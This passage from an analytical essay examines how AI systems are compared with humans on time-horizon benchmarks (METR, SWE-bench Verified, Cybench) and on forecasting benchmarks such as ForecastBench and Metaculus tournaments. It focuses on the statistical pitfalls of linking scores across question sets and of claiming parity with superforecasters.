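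Cybench and METR also measure human time differently. Cybench records how long the first solver in a competition took, which favours the fastest entrants, while METR averages the times of everyone it hired who succeeded. Agreement between the predictions and Cybench's times therefore doesn't show that an hour of human time represents the same difficulty on both benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that human annotators sorted into only four broad time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. BRIDGE's predictions rose from each range to the next and matched the ranges better than estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions.

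The benchmarks are linked through AI systems that attempted more than one of them. Six systems link METR's tasks to SWE-bench Verified and one links them to Cybench. No system attempted both METR's tasks and either of the other two benchmarks, so those two are linked to METR's tasks indirectly, through further systems. If a system's ability typically differs by half a unit between two benchmarks, the standard error in human time would be a factor of 1.5 for a link through one system and about 1.2 for a link through six.

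A direct measurement suggests that the error may be larger. Liu and colleagues estimated a time horizon of roughly two hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in their data. METR's figure is 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), or about 2.4 times as long. Some of the difference may arise because Liu and colleagues used results from the model at medium effort.

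A bigger problem is that some tasks take people a long time but are easy for AI. A person might need a day to read and summarise a 300-page report that a language model can summarise reliably. Because most models succeeded, BRIDGE would predict a short human time. This is another example of differential item functioning (DIF), and BRIDGE assumes there is little of it on the new benchmark.

For GDPval, which contains work tasks from 44 occupations, the predicted times cluster around 4 to 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues did not compare these predictions with human times. A language model marked the answers without experts' answers as a reference, so lenient marking could also have made the tasks look short.

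BRIDGE predicts that some SWE-bench tasks would take people up to 64 hours, and that winning a medal in a machine-learning competition would mostly take 4 to 64 hours. METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so predictions above eight hours assume that the line continues for up to three more doublings. On Cybench, Liu and colleagues left out tasks that no model had solved, because difficulty estimates for those tasks would be unreliable. People are most likely to be ahead of models on these tasks, and the only way to find out how long the tasks take people is to time them.

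## Forecasters and models that answered different questions

The answer to a question about the future cannot leak into a model's training data, because nobody knows it yet. But once the event has happened, the question is no longer a fair test for later models. People who made forecasts in 2024 and a model released in 2026 will therefore have answered different questions.

On ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, people and models initially answered the same questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with the general public and with superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, on 200 questions. Newer models have answered only later questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several of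 these newer models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

### Why average scores mislead

ForecastBench asks yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if it happens and 0 if not, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

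If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on the question, so even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. Suppose one forecaster answers questions whose true chance is 40% and always says 40%. These forecasts could not be better, but their expected score is 0.24. A second forecaster answers questions whose true chance is 5% and always says 15%. Their expected score is 0.0575, which looks four times as good even though every forecast is ten points off. With the same error on the first set of questions, the second forecaster's expected score would be 0.25.

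In one comparison of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. The shares would differ on other leaderboards, but a slightly easier set of questions can outweigh a real difference in skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each person's score with the average score on the same question, which works only if enough forecasters answer the same questions.

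### One round of human forecasts

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a recalculation from ForecastBench's public code and data, 39 superforecasters made the benchmark's human forecasts on 21 July 2024. They answered market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and dataset questions, which come from templates applied to data series, such as whether a country will have more riots than usual. By August 2026, they had scores on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. The dataset count exceeds the original 200 presumably because one dataset question can require up to eight forecasts. Each type makes up half of the overall score despite the difference in number.

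The institute said in July 2026 that it had not surveyed superforecasters since 2024 and planned a new round for that autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The comparison uses forecasts these 39 people made in 2024, before they could use today's AI systems.

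### The chain from 2024 to 2026

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a difficulty adjustment. For dataset questions, it uses a model with two effects:

score of forecaster i on question j = α_i + γ_j + error

Here α_i is the forecaster's effect and γ_j is the question's difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines the adjusted score as the raw score minus γ_j, plus the average difficulty of a reference set.

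Like the Rasch model, this leaves a free constant between any two unconnected groups of forecasters. The anchor here is a series of language models that answered questions in more than one round. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and model A scores 0.16. On the 2025 questions, A scores 0.20 and a newer model B scores 0.17. On the 2026 questions, B scores 0.12 and model C scores 0.08. A is 0.06 worse than the superforecasters, B is 0.03 better than A, and C is 0.04 better than B, so C is estimated to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters. If each of the three differences has a standard error of 0.01, the estimate of C's lead has a standard error of 0.017, which is larger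 than the lead.

The chain assumes that a linking model is equally good in both rounds. But a model learns nothing after its training ends, so its forecasts probably get worse as it ages. If A's 2025 score was 0.02 worse for this reason, B's lead over A is 0.02 too large, and C is really 0.01 behind the superforecasters. The institute limits this effect by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, so no single model can link the 2024 questions to those of 2026.

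The additive formula also assumes that a hard question worsens every forecaster's Brier score by the same amount. *An IRT forecasting model* describes an alternative in which questions can also differ in how well they separate strong forecasters from weak ones.

### The market as an anchor

For market questions on the main leaderboard, the institute instead treats the market price on the day forecasts are due as a forecaster that has answered every question, and uses the squared error of that price as the question's difficulty. A forecaster's adjusted score then depends only on its average lead over the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so they led by 0.0173. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, led the market by 0.0220 on later questions.

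Comparing the two leads assumes that the market was equally accurate in both periods. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, for example because traders now use AI, Cassi AI's system beat a stronger opponent than the superforecasters did, and the comparison understates the system's skill.

It also assumes that beating the market is equally difficult on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where the market's error is larger. When the market's squared error rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. This could have distorted the human comparison badly, but the superforecasters' questions happened to be a balanced mix of easy and hard, so correcting for the mix changes their lead by only 0.0006.

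In the institute's own simulations, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But a ranking of several hundred entries can be accurate overall even if the estimated gap between one group of people and the newest systems is wrong.

### Whether the intervals include link error

The institute tests for parity with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data. For dataset questions, the bootstrap includes link error only if it re-estimates the question difficulties in every resample. If the difficulties stay fixed, the intervals leave out any error in the chain of models. The institute did not say in its July announcement which method it uses, so readers can't assume that the intervals include link error. Neither method would account for bias from ageing models, though the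 institute does warn that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

For market questions, the difficulty is a known number, so the link adds no sampling error. Dominus resampled each forecaster's questions 2,000 times and found 95% intervals of 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters' lead over the market and 0.0055 to 0.0403 for the lead of Cassi AI's system. The AI system's lead was larger by 0.0047. Because the two sides answered different questions, their errors should be roughly independent, which gives that difference a standard error of about 0.012. The AI system could therefore plausibly be 0.02 worse than the superforecasters or 0.03 better.

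Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, good evidence of a small lead requires many questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that if both answer 100 questions and their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average scores must differ by more than 0.02 to rule out luck. For a difference of 0.005, the same formula requires 1,600 questions.

### Moving dates for parity

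In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017 and kept November 2026 as the projected month.

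In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced a new scale:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 on this scale, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. The institute still used a straight-line projection, but now applied it to the index. Changing the scale can move the projected date, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

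Four months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore can't distinguish these systems' accuracy from that of superforecasters. This is a weaker finding than equality, and wide intervals make it easier to reach. The institute says the results fit parity better than outperformance.

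In the latest scores, from August 2026, Cassi AI's system has 76.6 on market questions and superforecasters have 75.6. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported 80.3 for superforecasters in April, when the nearest AI system had 75.8. The superforecasters' lead over the market was the same in both months, but their score fell because harder questions had joined the pool and raised the average difficulty used to calculate it. Comparing the April human score with the August AI score would wrongly suggest that superforecasters were still ahead by almost four points.

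Both sides could also see a market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Copying that price would have scored about 70.9 in August. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, so its good score on market questions shows little about its own judgment. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters both scored well above 70.9 and came closer than any other entry to showing that they could beat the market.

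ForecastBench had over 500 entries by August, which is another reason for caution. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that with enough evaluations, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

The evidence for an AI lead is broader on dataset questions. In July, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary list covering only these questions. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage because looking up data and working out how often similar events happened in the past help in answering such questions.

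One could avoid the chain by giving new systems the 2024 questions. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a study that did this for two past ForecastBench rounds and found a Brier score of 0.108 for the AI system and 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast. But the outcomes were already public, and by the study's estimate, 1.65% of the system's search results contained later information, which could account for its 0.003 lead.

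### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has people and bots answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then compared the ten professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten best bots. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team.

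The head-to-head score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
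| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from that p-value and the score. In the second quarter of 2025, the one-sided p-value for the Pros' lead was 0.00001, so the same design can detect a large difference. The bots' improvement between that season and spring 2026 is also far too large to be due to chance.

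The summer result is close to zero, but it is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side, so it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

### Teams and individuals

Combining forecasts helps both people and bots, so a comparison should treat people and bots alike. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the result worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.3 for the top ten.

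ForecastBench uses the median of its superforecasters' forecasts as the human score. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post objected that this compares one model with a crowd, whose median is usually more accurate than any particular member. The objection applies less to Cassi AI's system, which combines several models. If a system matches the crowd's median, it is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

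Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually by total score on the shared questions. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These rankings don't support the claim that the best bot is better than the best professional, though many of the differences between neighbouring ranks could be due to chance.

### Which forecasters AI has passed

The evidence that bots outperform human forecasters is much stronger for the general public than for superforecasters. On ForecastBench, the median public forecast ranked second in 2024 and 22nd by October 2025. The public and the superforecasters answered the same questions, so the gap between them can be measured directly. If a system appears level with superforecasters, the chain of comparisons from 2024 to 2026 would have to be wrong by at least that gap for the system to be worse than the public.

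Results from open tournaments support the same conclusion, although their rankings need careful interpretation. One of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered few questions, which limited the points they could collect. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, which is below the middle. More specialised bots have since done better. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the Summer Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

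In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The Metaculus matches make it plausible that AI roughly equals a team of professionals. ForecastBench's results also suggest this, but its link between human and AI scores is much less secure. Neither source supports the claim that AI beats superforecasters or Pros.

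Only the Metaculus design could establish such a lead without relying on a doubtful link, and it could do so only over the Pros who took part and others like them. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring 2026, a two-point lead would be statistically significant only with about 330 shared questions, more than three times as many as the Pros answered that season.
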